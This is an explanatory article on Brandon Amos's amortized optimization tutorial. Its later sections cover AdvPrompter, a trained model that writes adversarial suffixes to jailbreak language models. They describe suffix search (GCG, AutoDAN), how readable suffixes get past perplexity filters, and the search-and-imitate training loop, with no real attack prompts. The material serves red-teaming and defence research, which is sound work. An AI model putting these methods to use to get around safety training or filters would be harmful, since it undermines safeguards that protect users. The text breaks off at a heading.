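# Brandon Amos's tutorial on amortized optimization and its use in adversarial prompting

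## Optimization problems that are solved again and again

Amortized optimization uses machine learning to speed up problems that must be solved many times in slightly different forms. An ordinary solver starts its search for the best answer from scratch each time. Amortized optimization replaces much of this searching with a model trained to predict the answer from a description of the problem. Researchers in statistics, robotics and several other fields developed versions of the idea separately, mostly without connecting them. Amos's *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) put their methods into one notation. In 2024, Amos and four co-authors applied the idea to adversarial prompting, the search for wordings that get a language model to answer requests it would normally refuse.

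Brandon Amos's research combines optimization and machine learning. His 2019 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University was about building optimization problems into machine-learning models, and in much of his later research, he trains networks to predict the solutions of such problems. He was a research scientist at Meta from 2019 to 2025, according to his online CV (Amos, 2025). His homepage has since listed him at Reflection AI, a New York company that released its first open model, Beam, in October 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*).

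### A robot that has to choose at every instant

An optimization problem consists of a set of options and a function to make as small as possible, called the objective. "Min" means the smallest value the function reaches, and "argmin" means the option that gives that value. For the function (y − 3)², the min is 0 and the argmin is 3.

Now take a walking robot, which is the tutorial's own running example. The options are the torques (turning forces) its motors could apply at each joint. The objective is a cost that comes out low when those torques bring the robot closer to its goal. The catch is that the best torques depend on the robot's posture and speed, and these change from one instant to the next. Amos writes the situation like this:

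y*(x) ∈ argmin_y f(y; x)

Here x is the context, meaning the current angles and velocities of the joints. The search varies the torques, y, but takes x as given, and the semicolon separates the two. The sign ∈ ("is one of") allows for ties. Each value of x defines an ordinary optimization problem, so varying x produces a continuum of problems. The solution map, y*(x), is the function that takes each context to its best answer.

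A toy case shows why the solution map is worth having. Suppose a cart stands x metres to the right of its mark, and a push of size y moves it by y metres. The cost is the squared distance left over plus the squared effort:

f(y; x) = (x + y)² + y²

Setting the derivative with respect to y to zero gives 2(x + y) + 2y = 0, so y*(x) = −x/2. For a cart 4 metres to the right, the best push is −2, which gives an objective value of 8. Doing nothing would give 16, and so would pushing the cart all the way back. The solution map y*(x) is a straight line, and its formula gives the best push for every cart position without a new search.

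Some real control problems are nearly this easy. If the system responds linearly and the cost is quadratic, engineers can solve the problem easily with a standard method, the linear quadratic regulator. Controlling a humanoid robot is harder. The solver has to start from a guess, measure the objective, adjust the guess, and repeat until the improvement becomes negligible. By then the robot has moved, and the solver has a new problem to work on. Amos notes that such problems quickly become the bottleneck of the larger system.

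But the solution map exists even when nobody can write it down. In most of the applications the tutorial covers, it is also smooth, so a slightly different posture calls for slightly different torques. In *Learning with Differentiable and Amortized Optimization*, a talk at New York University, Amos (2023)'s main criticism of traditional methods was that they start from scratch each time and ignore the structure that instances share. A neural network trained across many contexts can learn this structure and approximate the map. The tutorial organizes the field around two choices, how to train the network and whether to let it use the objective while it predicts.

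### Paying once, using many times

Amortizing a cost means paying it up front and spreading it over many later uses, as a bakery does with the price of an oven. Amortized optimization does the same with computation. Training the model takes a lot of computation, but each prediction afterwards takes little.

Suppose training takes C units of compute, searching from scratch takes s per problem, and predicting a solution takes p. Solving N problems then takes N·s by search and C + N·p by amortization, so amortization uses less compute once N exceeds C/(s − p). Amortization is wasteful for a problem that comes up once, but a robot that faces a new state many times a second may reach the break-even point quickly. This comparison leaves out solution quality. A prediction only approximates the solution, and a search can usually find a better answer by running longer. Amos's slides for a 2024 talk,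 *On LLM prompt optimization and amortization*, use the familiar contrast between slow and fast thinking to describe search and prediction.

The term "amortization" came into optimization from statistics. Many statistical models explain observations by hidden causes. Given one observation, the statistician wants a probability distribution over the causes that could have produced it, but for most interesting models nobody can calculate that distribution exactly. Variational inference instead searches a family of manageable distributions for the one closest to the true distribution, which means solving a new optimization problem for every observation. The amortized version trains one network that takes in an observation and returns the distribution directly, so the computation spent on training is spread over all the observations. Amos traces the term to papers from the variational inference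 community, including work by Stuhlmüller and colleagues in 2013 and, in 2014, by Gershman and Goodman, Kingma and Welling, and Rezende and colleagues.

Reinforcement learning researchers, who build systems that improve by trial and reward, had long been amortizing optimization under another name. They train a policy, a function from states to actions, and often estimate a Q-value, the total reward to expect after taking a given action in a given state. The best action has the highest Q-value or, in the notation above, minimizes f(u; x) = −Q(x, u), where the action u corresponds to y. One could search for that action afresh in every state, but the robot needs its next move at once. Amos writes that reinforcement learning researchers "almost exclusively" amortize the problem with a learned policy. On this reading, a policy is an approximate solution map.

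Control and statistical estimation both began with problems that have closed-form solutions. Control started with linear systems and quadratic costs, and estimation started with Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. When both fields moved on to more realistic problems, they no longer had such formulas and had to compute approximations step by step, which was slower. Learned predictors recovered some of the lost speed.

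The tutorial's main example of the speedup is a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses each image into a short uncertain code and learns to rebuild the image from it. Finding the best code for a given image is one of the inference problems just described. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the autoencoder's network predicts the solutions to a batch of 1,024 such problems in 0.4 milliseconds. Solving the same batch from scratch, to the same quality, takes 8 seconds. Amos gives the ratio as 25,000, while these times give 20,000, presumably because they are rounded.

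The speed-up matters because training the autoencoder requires solving these problems at every step. Amos writes that over millions of steps, it is the difference between finishing in a few hours and in a month. That seems to understate the gap, since a million steps at 8 seconds each would take about 93 days, while the predictions would take under seven minutes. The example is close to a best case for amortization, because the images are small and similar, the codes are continuous, and the model has a vast supply of practice problems. Other problems may lack these advantages, so the 25,000-fold speed-up should not be taken as typical.

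### Language models, refusals and suffixes

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, it picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats.

The same probabilities can also score a text that somebody else wrote. Multiply the probability of each token given the ones before it, and the product is the probability of the whole text. Long texts always come out with tiny products, so researchers correct for length and report perplexity:

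perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric average probability per token. If a two-token text has probabilities 1/2 and 1/8, the average is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. Readable prose has low perplexity because each word is fairly predictable from the ones before it, while random strings have very high perplexity. Defenders can therefore filter prompts with little compute by blocking any whose perplexity is suspiciously high.

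A model trained only to continue text will continue harmful text as readily as any other, so developers add safety training. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes one common approach, which is to collect harmful requests by hand and fine-tune the model (train it further) to refuse them or respond appropriately. After this training, a model may still refuse a request in one wording and comply with it in another. A wording that gets past the training is known as a jailbreak. In his 2026 talk *On prompt optimization and coding agents*, Amos described the underlying problem as language models being "not prompt invariant". The harms he listed include chatbots that encourage self-harm, coding agents that run malicious commands, and medical systems that leak private records.

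Red-teaming is the practice of deliberately looking for such failures before attackers find them. People can do it by hand, for instance by trying different suffixes, which are extra text added to the end of a request. In the abstract of their 2024 paper, Amos and his co-authors call this inefficient and time-consuming. An optimizer can do the search instead. The instruction is the context x, the suffix, usually written q, is the variable to optimize, and the objective measures how far the model under test is from giving the reply it should withhold.

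This is the same kind of problem as the robot's, but the options are harder to search. In Amos's slides, the vocabulary has roughly 100,000 tokens and the suffix has 20 positions, so there are about 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible suffixes. A computer that tried a billion of them per second would need 10⁹¹ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Tokens also don't allow the small adjustments that help with torques. An engineer can turn a motor up by one percent and see the result improve, but there is no token one percent of the way from one word to another.

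Several methods from 2023 searched this space anyway. The best known is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), by Zou and colleagues. Two others share the name AutoDAN, one by Liu and colleagues and the other by Zhu and colleagues. Broadly, all of them build or revise added text bit by bit, score the candidates against the objective, and keep those that score well. In their basic form they do this for one instruction at a time. GCG also has a "universal" version that looks for a single suffix to serve many instructions, but that suffix does not adapt to x.

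The same 2024 abstract lists three problems with automatic methods: the text they find is often gibberish that a perplexity filter catches easily, they may need access to the internals of the model under test, and the search over tokens is slow. The slow search matters most for defence. A team that wants to test a model on 500 instructions has to run 500 searches. If it then trains the model on what it found, the model changes, and the old suffixes are little help in finding its new weaknesses, so the team has to search again. Paulus and colleagues describe this alternation of attack and retraining as the standard procedure.

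In the 2026 slides, Amos lists three drawbacks of solving for one prompt at a time: each search can be slow, the optimization problems keep recurring, and nothing learned in one search carries over to the next. He claims that amortization helps with all three. For the first two, this follows almost from the definition, but the third depends on whether good suffixes for similar instructions have enough in common for a model to predict them. There are physical reasons to expect similar robot states to call for similar torques, but language offers no such guarantee, so the question can only be settled by experiment.

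## The tutorial's framework, 2022–2023

Amos posted the tutorial to the preprint server arXiv in February 2022. Its original title ended with "for learning to optimize over continuous domains" and still appears on his code repository, *amortized optimization tutorial*. The journal *Foundations and Trends in Machine Learning* published it in 2023, at 141 pages and under a shorter title, and Amos has revised the preprint since. To bring the scattered methods together, he wrote a single template and filled it in for each of them.

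### Six parts

Definition 1 in the tutorial is the template. It describes an amortized optimization method as a list of six things:

𝒜 = (f, 𝒴, 𝒳, p(x), ŷ_θ, ℒ)

- f is the objective.
- 𝒴 is the domain, the set of options. In the tutorial it is ℝⁿ, meaning all lists of n real numbers.
- 𝒳 is the context space, the set of all contexts that could come up.
- p(x) is a probability distribution over contexts, which gives the more common ones more weight.
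- ŷ_θ is the amortization model, a function from contexts to options. The θ stands for its adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network.
- ℒ is the loss, the number that training makes small by adjusting θ.

The objective f is used to score one option in one context, and the loss ℒ to score the whole model across contexts.

In the tutorial's humanoid experiment, a context is 45 numbers describing the robot's joints and an option is 17 torques. The objective is the negated Q-value and the model is the policy. The distribution p(x) covers the states the robot gets into. If the robot seldom falls over, fallen postures get little weight in training, and the policy can perform badly in them without raising the loss much.

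The definition follows Rui Shu's blog post *amortized optimization* (2017), which has the same components in different notation. Amos treats f, 𝒴, 𝒳 and p(x) as given by the problem, so the designer chooses the model and the loss. Shu was less sure that p(x) is given, because sometimes the problem doesn't include one. In style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of a painting, the designer has to come up with a distribution over art styles.

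### Predicting with or without the objective

A fully amortized model maps the context to a solution without accessing the objective f. Training may use f, but each prediction afterward takes one pass through the network. Amos writes that such models work best when the solution map is predictable, the contexts are not too varied, and the solutions have at most hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

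A semi-amortized model does use f while it predicts, typically over several steps. The standard example builds K steps of gradient descent into the model:

ŷ⁰ = θ

ŷᵗ = ŷᵗ⁻¹ − α ∇_y f(ŷᵗ⁻¹; x),  for t = 1, …, K

The gradient ∇_y f points in the direction f rises fastest, so each step moves in the opposite direction, by an amount that depends on the step size α. The model's output is ŷᴷ. Training adjusts only the starting point θ, which is the same for every context x, and x affects the output through the gradient.

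The cart from the previous section shows how learning the starting point, θ, can help. Its objective, (x + y)² + y², has the gradient 2x + 4y. With x = 4, a step size of 0.1 and a starting point of 0, the first three steps lead to −0.8, −1.28 and about −1.57. Each step covers 40 percent of the remaining distance to the best push, −2. If the carts always stood between 3 and 5 metres to the right, spread evenly, training would move θ to −2, the middle of the range of best pushes. Three steps from there would bring even the cart at 5 metres within 0.11 of its best push, compared with 0.54 when starting from 0.

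To adjust θ, the training procedure must compute how a change in the starting point affects the end point. For the cart, each step multiplies the change by 0.6, so 0.216 of it is left after three steps. In general, the multiplier at each step is I − α∇²f, where ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives, and the procedure needs the product of all K multipliers. This takes a lot of computation for large models, and the product can become very large. For these reasons, Amos notes, most methods of this kind train through only tens of steps, while solving the problem from scratch may take 100,000 or more than a million. Dropping the second derivatives, which means treating every multiplier as the identity matrix I, takes less computation. Finn and colleagues tried this in 2017 with MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which learns initial network weights that a few gradient steps can adapt to a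 new task, and the approximation worked well in some cases.

Semi-amortization resembles warm-starting, where a trained model supplies the first guess and an ordinary solver improves it. But a warm-start model is trained only on the quality of its guess, while a semi-amortized model is trained on the quality of the answer after the solver's last step. Training therefore adjusts θ to give the starting point from which the steps reach the best answer. That need not be the point closest to the solution, since a solver can get stuck at a nearby point and make good progress from one further away. Amos cites a 2018 comparison on variational autoencoders by Kim and colleagues, in which training through the steps helped.

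Researchers developed such models because they were dissatisfied with plain prediction. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (Marino, Yue and Mandt, 2018) argued that models that map data directly to an answer have an "amortization gap", because their answers fall short of what full optimization would reach. The paper proposed iterative models to close this gap.

### Training on solutions or on the objective

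A regression-based loss compares the model's predictions with known solutions:

ℒ_reg = 𝔼_{x∼p(x)} ‖y*(x) − ŷ_θ(x)‖²

An objective-based loss puts the predictions straight into the objective:

ℒ_obj = 𝔼_{x∼p(x)} f(ŷ_θ(x); x)

The symbol 𝔼 means the average over contexts drawn from p(x).

Regression requires solved examples, and running the slow solver to produce them can take a lot of computation. Training then needs neither f nor its gradient, which helps when evaluating f means running a long simulation. The examples also carry global information, because y*(x) is the best option anywhere. An objective-based loss needs no solved examples, and Amos lists it as the faster choice. But it often needs the gradient of f, and it can get stuck in a local optimum, an option that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

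Another weakness of regression is that a prediction's distance from the solution is a poor guide to its objective value. Let f = 100y₁² + y₂², which is minimized at (0, 0). The predictions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally far from the solution and have the same regression loss, but the first has an objective value of 100 and the second a value of 1. Weighting the dimensions differently could fix this, though Amos says people often don't.

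The losses differ most when a problem has several solutions. Take

f(y; x) = (y² − x)²,  with x = 4

Both y = 2 and y = −2 bring the objective to zero. Suppose the solved examples contain each of them equally often, and the model predicts a single number ŷ. The regression loss is then

½(ŷ − 2)² + ½(ŷ + 2)² = ŷ² + 4

This is smallest at ŷ = 0, where f = 16. The model has averaged two perfect answers into a bad one, and more data of the same kind won't help. Using ŷ as a warm start for gradient descent won't help either, because the derivative of f, 4y(y² − 4), is zero at y = 0 and the iterate never moves.

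Objective-based training avoids this problem if it starts anywhere other than 0 and takes small enough steps. Starting from ŷ = 1 with a step size of 0.05, the prediction moves to 1.6, then to about 2.06, and converges to 2. Starting from −1, it would converge to −2. In both cases f approaches zero, but the model learns only one of the two solutions.

To keep both, the model can predict a distribution. In Remark 1, Amos notes that regression can use measures other than squared distance, including the likelihood of a probabilistic model over candidate solutions. The loss becomes −𝔼 log p_θ(y* | x), which is low when the model gives the known solutions high probability. In the example it equals

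−½ log p_θ(2 | 4) − ½ log p_θ(−2 | 4)

If the model assigns probabilities to a finite set of numbers that includes 2 and −2, the probabilities of those two can add up to at most 1, and the loss is smallest when each is ½. Every sample from the trained model is then a perfect answer. This requires a flexible enough model. A single bell curve fitted to the same examples would peak at 0, and most of its samples would be wrong. Language models are flexible enough, and developers ordinarily train them with a likelihood loss of this type.

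Amos also relates objective-based training to ordinary optimization. If there is only one context and the model simply outputs θ, training it by gradient descent is the same as solving the problem by gradient descent. With many contexts, the same updates change parameters that all the problems share. He therefore expects objective-based training to work best where a gradient-based solver would succeed anyway, but allows for exceptions because a shared model can draw on other instances. The tutorial includes one case where sharing made solutions better as well as faster to compute. Sercu and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict the parameters of a statistical model for each protein, and its predictions beat the classical method. They attribute this to the limited data available for any one protein.

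How much the choice of loss matters also depends on whether a solver refines the prediction afterwards. Amos's *On amortizing convex conjugates for optimal transport* (2022) is about finding the optimal way to move one distribution of mass onto another. The methods it covers repeatedly solve a small inner problem for every sample point, and a model can predict those solutions. Amos's 2024 talk, *Amortized optimization-based reasoning and AI*, presented the results as the percentage of variance left unexplained, so lower is better. In one set of tests, a model with an objective-based loss scored 2.00 in 16 dimensions and failed in 32, with a score above 100. When a standard solver refined each prediction, the scores were 1.12 and 1.92. A regression-trained model with the same refinement scored almost the same, 1.14 and 1.93, so the solver mattered far more than the loss in these tests.

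### Training without gradients

Sometimes the objective has no usable gradient, or training through many steps makes the gradient unstable. The tutorial offers ways around this, and Amos interprets most of them as perturbing the model's predictions slightly, seeing which perturbations lower the loss, and moving the parameters towards those.

A semi-amortized model can be trained with reinforcement learning. Because it makes a series of moves, a designer can treat it as a policy and reward it for lowering the objective. Ichnowski and colleagues (2021) used a similar approach to speed up an existing solver for quadratic problems. Their network chooses only the solver's step size. Its reward is −1 while the problem is unsolved and 0 once it is solved, so the best policy is the one that finishes soonest. This method doesn't require differentiating through the solver.

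The other way is to smooth the loss by averaging it over random changes to the parameters:

ℒ_smooth(ŷ_θ) = 𝔼_{ε∼𝒩(0, σ²I)} ℒ(ŷ_{θ+ε})

Here ε is Gaussian noise with variance σ². An optimizer can estimate the average from samples of the loss alone, and enough noise smooths out small dips where training would otherwise get stuck. Amos warns that the noise may also move the optimum. In the two-solution example, if the model outputs θ directly, the smoothed objective has its minima at ±√(4 − 3σ²). Without noise, these are the correct solutions, ±2. With σ² = 1, the minima are at ±1, where the true objective is 9. Once σ² reaches 4/3, the only minimum is at 0, the same bad answer that regression gave. One possible remedy is to reduce the noise as training goes on.

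### Old methods in the new notation

With the template filled in, methods from different fields turn out to differ in only a few entries.

| Method | Objective f | Option y | Context x | Model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | negated evidence lower bound | distribution over codes | image | fully amortized | objective-based |
| Semi-amortized autoencoder | negated evidence lower bound | distribution over codes | image | semi-amortized | objective-based |
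| Deterministic policy gradient | negated Q-value | action | state | fully amortized | objective-based |
| Behavioural cloning | negated Q-value | action | state | fully amortized | regression-based |
| MAML | loss on a task | network weights | task | semi-amortized | objective-based |

The evidence lower bound in the autoencoder rows measures how well a code lets the model rebuild the image, minus a penalty for codes that differ from a standard distribution. The options are Gaussian distributions, each fully described by a list of real numbers, its means and variances. The network predicts those numbers, so the problem still fits the template.

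The deterministic policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method, trains a policy towards actions with high Q-values. Behavioural cloning instead trains a policy to copy an expert's actions. Amos points out that behavioural cloning differs from the other methods because it assumes no knowledge of the expert's objective. The tutorial lists an objective f for it only on the assumption that the expert was optimizing something.

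For the humanoid, the trained policy predicted actions for 1,000 states in 0.65 milliseconds, about 1,000 times faster than optimizing the Q-value from scratch, compared with a 25,000-fold gain for the autoencoder. Amos acknowledges that errors in the Q-value, which also comes from a neural network, complicate the comparison. More thorough optimization may find actions that only look good because of those errors, and the robot then does worse. Policies that optimize step by step are more prone to this than fully amortized ones. A smaller amortization gap is therefore useful only to the extent that the objective is accurate.

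### Limits

Amos deliberately kept Definition 1 narrow. It covers continuous options without constraints, and p(x) stays fixed throughout training. Simple constraints are easy to add back. For instance, a network can keep its output within a motor's limits just by applying tanh, which maps any real number to one between −1 and 1. *On amortized optimization for RL, Bayesian optimization, and biology* (Amos, 2025) includes constraints in the general problem from the start.

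A changing p(x) is harder to handle, and the tutorial's last chapter lists it among the open problems. The contexts may drift because the world changes, or because the model is part of a larger learning system that influences which contexts come up. Even without this drift, users will probably give a finished model some contexts unlike those it trained on.

An amortized method can beat the convergence rates of classical algorithms on problems from its training distribution, because it is tuned to those problems while a classical algorithm is designed for a whole class. However, there is no general guarantee that a network's prediction will be close to the solution. Amos writes that in practice these methods "can deeply struggle to generalize". For semi-amortized models, some researchers have restored guarantees by keeping each update close to that of an algorithm known to converge. A simpler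 safeguard is to check every prediction and pass the bad ones to an ordinary solver. This works well for convex problems, where a zero gradient proves that the answer is optimal. The check is weaker for other problems. In the two-solution example, y = 0 has a zero gradient but an objective value of 16.

Performance is also awkward to measure, because a model may reach a low objective value in very few steps and still take longer than a specialized algorithm if each step is slow. Amos says training the model often takes more computation than solving the original problems. He gives his own work with Venkataraman as one of two examples where amortizing the solver inside a larger model often did not shorten the time needed to train that larger model from scratch.

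In the successes Amos lists, the objective is smooth with unique solutions, the contexts are narrow, and the surrounding system can tolerate poor answers early in training. Usually a classical method could already solve any single instance reasonably well. Amos writes that amortization "does not magically solve otherwise intractable optimization problems", and it typically can't match standard solvers when a task demands high accuracy.

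Amos left discrete problems almost entirely out of the tutorial, because learning from derivatives is often impossible for them and the methods are very different. AdvPrompter generates text, which is discrete, so it falls outside the tutorial's stated scope.

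## AdvPrompter, 2024: from a search for each prompt to a trained generator

Amos objected to solving for one prompt at a time because the search is slow, similar problems keep recurring, and nothing learned in one search helps the next. In the tutorial's terms, such a problem suits amortization. In his 2024 slides, Amos proposes to "Train another LLM to amortize the prompt optimization" (an LLM is a large language model). In another talk that year, *Amortized optimization for OT and LLMs*, he presented the result alongside his work on optimal transport as a second use of the same technique. In *AdvPrompter* (2024), Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues reach the idea through three optimization problems: finding a suffix for one instruction, finding one suffix for many instructions, and training a model that writes a suffix for each.

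### The best suffix for one instruction

For a harmless stand-in, imagine that a developer has trained a model to refuse to write poetry. The instruction x is "Write a poem about rain", and the desired reply y begins "Here is a poem about rain". Problem 1 is to find the suffix q that makes this objective smallest:

L(x, q, y) = ℓ_φ(y | x, q) + λ ℓ_η(q | x)

The first term measures how unlikely the desired reply is:

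ℓ_φ(y | x, q) = −Σ γₜ log p_φ(yₜ | x, q, earlier reply tokens)

Here p_φ is the probability under the target model, whose parameters φ stay fixed. The weights γₜ get smaller later in the reply, so the first few tokens count most. A reply that opens by agreeing will probably continue that way.

The second term measures how unnatural the suffix is:

ℓ_η(q | x) = −Σ log p_η(qₜ | x, earlier suffix tokens)

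These probabilities come from a separate base language model without safety training. The term equals the number of tokens in the suffix times the logarithm of its perplexity. A suffix with a low value is therefore more likely to pass a perplexity filter, though a longer suffix has a higher value at the same perplexity.

The weight λ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. Suppose suffix A is a random string with probability 10⁻⁴⁰ under the base model, and it gives the desired reply a probability of 1/2. Suffix B is ordinary prose with probability 10⁻¹², and it gives the reply a probability of 1/10. With every γₜ set to 1, the first term is 0.69 for A and 2.30 for B, while the second is 92.1 for A and 27.6 for B. A has the lower total if λ is zero, but B does if λ is 0.1, with 5.1 against 9.9 for A.

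A low value of L doesn't guarantee a poem, because the first term covers only a reply fixed in advance, usually just its opening. Amos points out in his 2026 slides that this relies on the model to continue sensibly. The target model might write "Here is a poem about rain" and then change the subject. The humanoid's Q-value had a similar weakness, since a more thorough optimizer could find actions that scored well without being good.

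### One suffix for all, or a model that writes them

Problem 1 is the one that GCG and AutoDAN solve afresh for each instruction. Problem 2 asks for a single suffix that works across a whole set D of instructions and desired replies:

min_q Σ L(x, q, y), summed over the pairs (x, y) in D

Earlier researchers had found that such universal suffixes also transfer better to models other than the one they were optimized against. Paulus and colleagues suggest that this is because the instructions share information. But a fixed suffix may fit some instructions badly, in grammar or in meaning. For example, words that read naturally after a request for a poem may make no sense after one for a train timetable.

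Problem 3 keeps the sum but replaces the single suffix with a model q_θ, which reads the instruction and writes a suffix for it:

min_θ Σ L(x, q_θ(x), y), summed over the same pairs

This model, AdvPrompter, doesn't take the desired reply y as input, because y usually follows from x by a simple change of wording, as in the poem example.

In the cart example from the first section, where the cost is (x + y)² + y², suppose one cart is 4 metres to the right of its mark and another is 4 metres to the left. Separate searches find pushes of −2 and 2, for a total cost of 16. If both carts must get the same push, the best choice is 0, and the total cost is 32. A model of the form θx can learn θ = −1/2, which brings the total back to 16 and also gives the right push for carts it wasn't trained on.

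For suffixes, the best achievable totals follow the same order:

Σ min_q L(x, q, y) ≤ min_θ Σ L(x, q_θ(x), y) ≤ min_q Σ L(x, q, y)

The first inequality holds because no model can beat the best suffix for each instruction. The second holds as long as the model can ignore its input and write the same suffix every time. Paulus and colleagues don't state these inequalities, but both follow directly from the three problems. The inequalities apply only to the best possible solutions, though, and training may end far from the best θ.

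### The tutorial's six parts

In a remark after Problem 3, Paulus and colleagues call their approach "an instance of amortized optimization" and cite the tutorial. They describe q_θ as the amortization model for Problem 1 and the training as objective-based. They don't go through Definition 1 part by part, but its six entries are easy to fill in:

| Part of the definition | In the tutorial | In AdvPrompter |
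|---|---|---|
| Objective | f(y; x) | L(x, q, y) |
| Domain | lists of real numbers, ℝⁿ | sequences of tokens |
| Context space | all contexts x | instructions, each with a desired reply |
| Distribution over contexts | p(x) | the training pairs in D, equally weighted |
| Amortization model | ŷ_θ(x) | a language model, q_θ(x) |
| Loss | regression-based or objective-based | the sum in Problem 3, which training lowers indirectly |

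The tutorial and AdvPrompter use the letters y and L differently. In the tutorial, y is the solution, but in AdvPrompter y is the desired reply and q is the solution. The tutorial's ℒ is the loss for the whole model, while AdvPrompter's L is the objective for a single suffix.

AdvPrompter trains on a narrow distribution of contexts. Its training pairs are 60 percent of AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful instructions with desired replies, so the generator learns its solution map from 312 examples. The tutorial's autoencoder, by comparison, had tens of thousands of images. AdvPrompter partly compensates by starting as a copy of the base model, which can already write readable text, so it only has to learn which readable text to write.

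### Why gradients don't get through

The obvious way to solve Problem 3 is to compute how L changes with θ and adjust θ to reduce L. The autoencoder and many robot policies learn this way. With text, this method faces two separate obstacles.

The first is that tokens are discrete. Suppose the generator always picks the likelier next word, and gives "calm" a probability of 51 percent and "quiet" 49 percent. If a small change in θ lowers the 51 to 50.9, the output and the objective stay the same. If the probability falls below 50 percent, the generator writes "quiet" instead and the objective jumps. Plotted against θ, the objective looks like a staircase, with a slope that is zero on every step and undefined at the edges, so the slope can't show which way to change θ.

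The other obstacle is that changing one token alters the conditions for every token after it, which would be a problem even if words could change gradually. Paulus and colleagues compare this to controlling a robot arm with many joints. Turning the shoulder moves every segment beyond it, so if all the joints are adjusted at once to point their own segments the right way, each has to be corrected repeatedly for the movement of the others. It is much easier to set each joint to its correct angle relative to the previous segment.

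Teacher forcing is the language-model equivalent of giving each joint its angle. If the target sentence is "The cat sat down", training raises the probability of "sat" after "The cat", even if the model itself would have written "The dog". Each token's training signal is stable because it doesn't depend on the model's own earlier choices. But teacher forcing needs a target sentence, and Problem 3 doesn't provide one.

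Reinforcement learning can do without both gradients through the text and targets. If the generator samples its words instead of always taking the likeliest, its average objective does change smoothly with θ:

Σ_q p_θ(q | x) L(x, q, y)

An algorithm can then try suffixes, score them, and make the high-scoring ones more probable. Paulus and colleagues tried this with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method for fine-tuning language models, and rewarded the generator for making the desired reply more likely. As a check, they first trained the generator on a single instruction, and it found a suffix that worked. But on the full training set, the objective fell much less than with their own method, and the attack success rate didn't improve.

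They offer two possible reasons. The generator chooses among about 32,000 tokens at every position, whereas earlier work that used similar methods for prompts used vocabularies of 50 to 200. Rewards were also sparse, because most suffixes don't work at all. PPO is usually applied when most of the model's answers are already decent and training only has to favour the better ones.

The single-instruction check was an instance of Problem 1, so PPO could solve one problem but didn't learn the map from instructions to solutions. This failure is only weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general, since the paper reports only one configuration.

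### Search nearby, imitate, repeat

The method that worked makes its own targets. It alternates between two steps, starting with a search:

q(x, y) = argmin_q [ L(x, q, y) + λ ℓ_θ(q | x) ]

The added term, ℓ_θ, is the negative log-probability of the suffix under the generator. The search aims for a suffix that scores better than the generator's current one, and this term keeps it close to what the generator might already write.

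In the second step, the generator learns to imitate what the search found:

min_θ Σ ℓ_θ(q(x, y) | x), summed over the pairs in D

This step is ordinary language-model training with teacher forcing and does not use the objective L directly, so it avoids both obstacles. The search then starts again from the slightly better generator.

Why should this solve Problem 3? An appendix to the paper derives it. Problem 3 is the same as minimizing L over both θ and the suffixes, on the condition that every suffix is the one the generator writes, q = q_θ(x). This condition is hard to enforce, so Paulus and colleagues replace it with a penalty for suffixes that the generator finds improbable, which gives

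min over θ and all q of Σ [ L(x, q, y) + λ ℓ_θ(q | x) ]

The search step finds the best q for a fixed θ. When q is fixed instead, L is constant because it doesn't depend on θ, so only the imitation step is left.

The cart example illustrates the alternation between search and training. The cart is at 4 metres, the model's output is just θ, which starts at 0, and the penalty is 2(q − θ)². The search minimizes (4 + q)² + q² + 2(q − θ)², which gives q = θ/2 − 1, or −1 in the first round. Training then sets the model's output to this value, so θ becomes −1. The next two targets are −1.5 and −1.75, and each round halves the remaining distance to the best push, −2. A heavier penalty would make the steps shorter.

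If both steps were exact, the penalized total could never rise, since each step minimizes it over one set of variables. In practice both are approximate, because the search covers a tiny part of the space and each imitation step is a small update. Even an exact solution would solve the penalized version, which can differ from Problem 3. The derivation explains why the procedure is sensible but doesn't guarantee that it reaches the best generator.

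The search uses no gradients from the target model. The generator supplies likely continuations, and the search scores them with the objective and keeps good ones. This requires the target model's output probabilities but not its internals, which Paulus and colleagues call "graybox" access. They argue that gradients are of limited use here because the space is discrete and the objective very uneven, and because requiring readable text already rules out most of the options.

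The two steps also help each other. Early in training, the search finds worse suffixes than AutoDAN because the untrained generator supplies poor candidates. Later it matches or surpasses AutoDAN while examining far fewer candidates. Something learned in earlier searches is evidently helping later ones, which addresses the third of Amos's difficulties. But the training loop keeps returning to the same instructions, so some of the gain could come from memorizing them. Testing whether the generator has learned something more general requires instructions outside the training set.

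### Is the training objective-based?

In a remark, the paper describes the training as objective-based. This fits the goal of the training, since Problem 3 has exactly the form of the tutorial's objective-based loss. It doesn't fit the individual updates to the generator, which never differentiate L. Each update raises the likelihood of a target suffix, and by the tutorial's Remark 1, a likelihood over candidate solutions is a form of regression. In the abstract of the conference version, Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) write of "an alternating optimization algorithm", which doesn't classify the training as either objective-based or regression-based.

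It is also an unusual kind of regression, because the targets are only better than the generator's current output, not known solutions, and they change as the generator learns.

The tutorial contains similar methods, although Paulus and colleagues don't draw the comparison. Predictive sparse decomposition, published by Kavukcuoglu and colleagues in 2010, trains a network to predict compact codes for its inputs. The method improves its approximate solutions while the network is still learning from them, and Amos lists it as regression-based. Guided policy search, from robotics, improves a controller within a local region and trains a policy to match it. AdvPrompter also fits Amos's general account of learning without gradients, with its search supplying the perturbations.

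The choice of label matters in practice because the two losses favor different generators. Suppose an instruction has two effective suffixes, with objective values of 2 and 3. The average objective is lowest when the generator writes the first one every time. If the search finds both equally often, likelihood training instead teaches the generator to write each half the time, for an average of 2.5. This is worse by the standard of Problem 3, but it may well be better for someone testing a model, since two different weaknesses are more informative than one, and a second attempt is more likely to succeed if it differs from the first. This repeats the two-solution example with a language model flexible enough to keep both answers. Paulus and colleagues encourage such variety by storing promising suffixes from earlier searches and training on them again.

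### Fully amortized, with a small search on top

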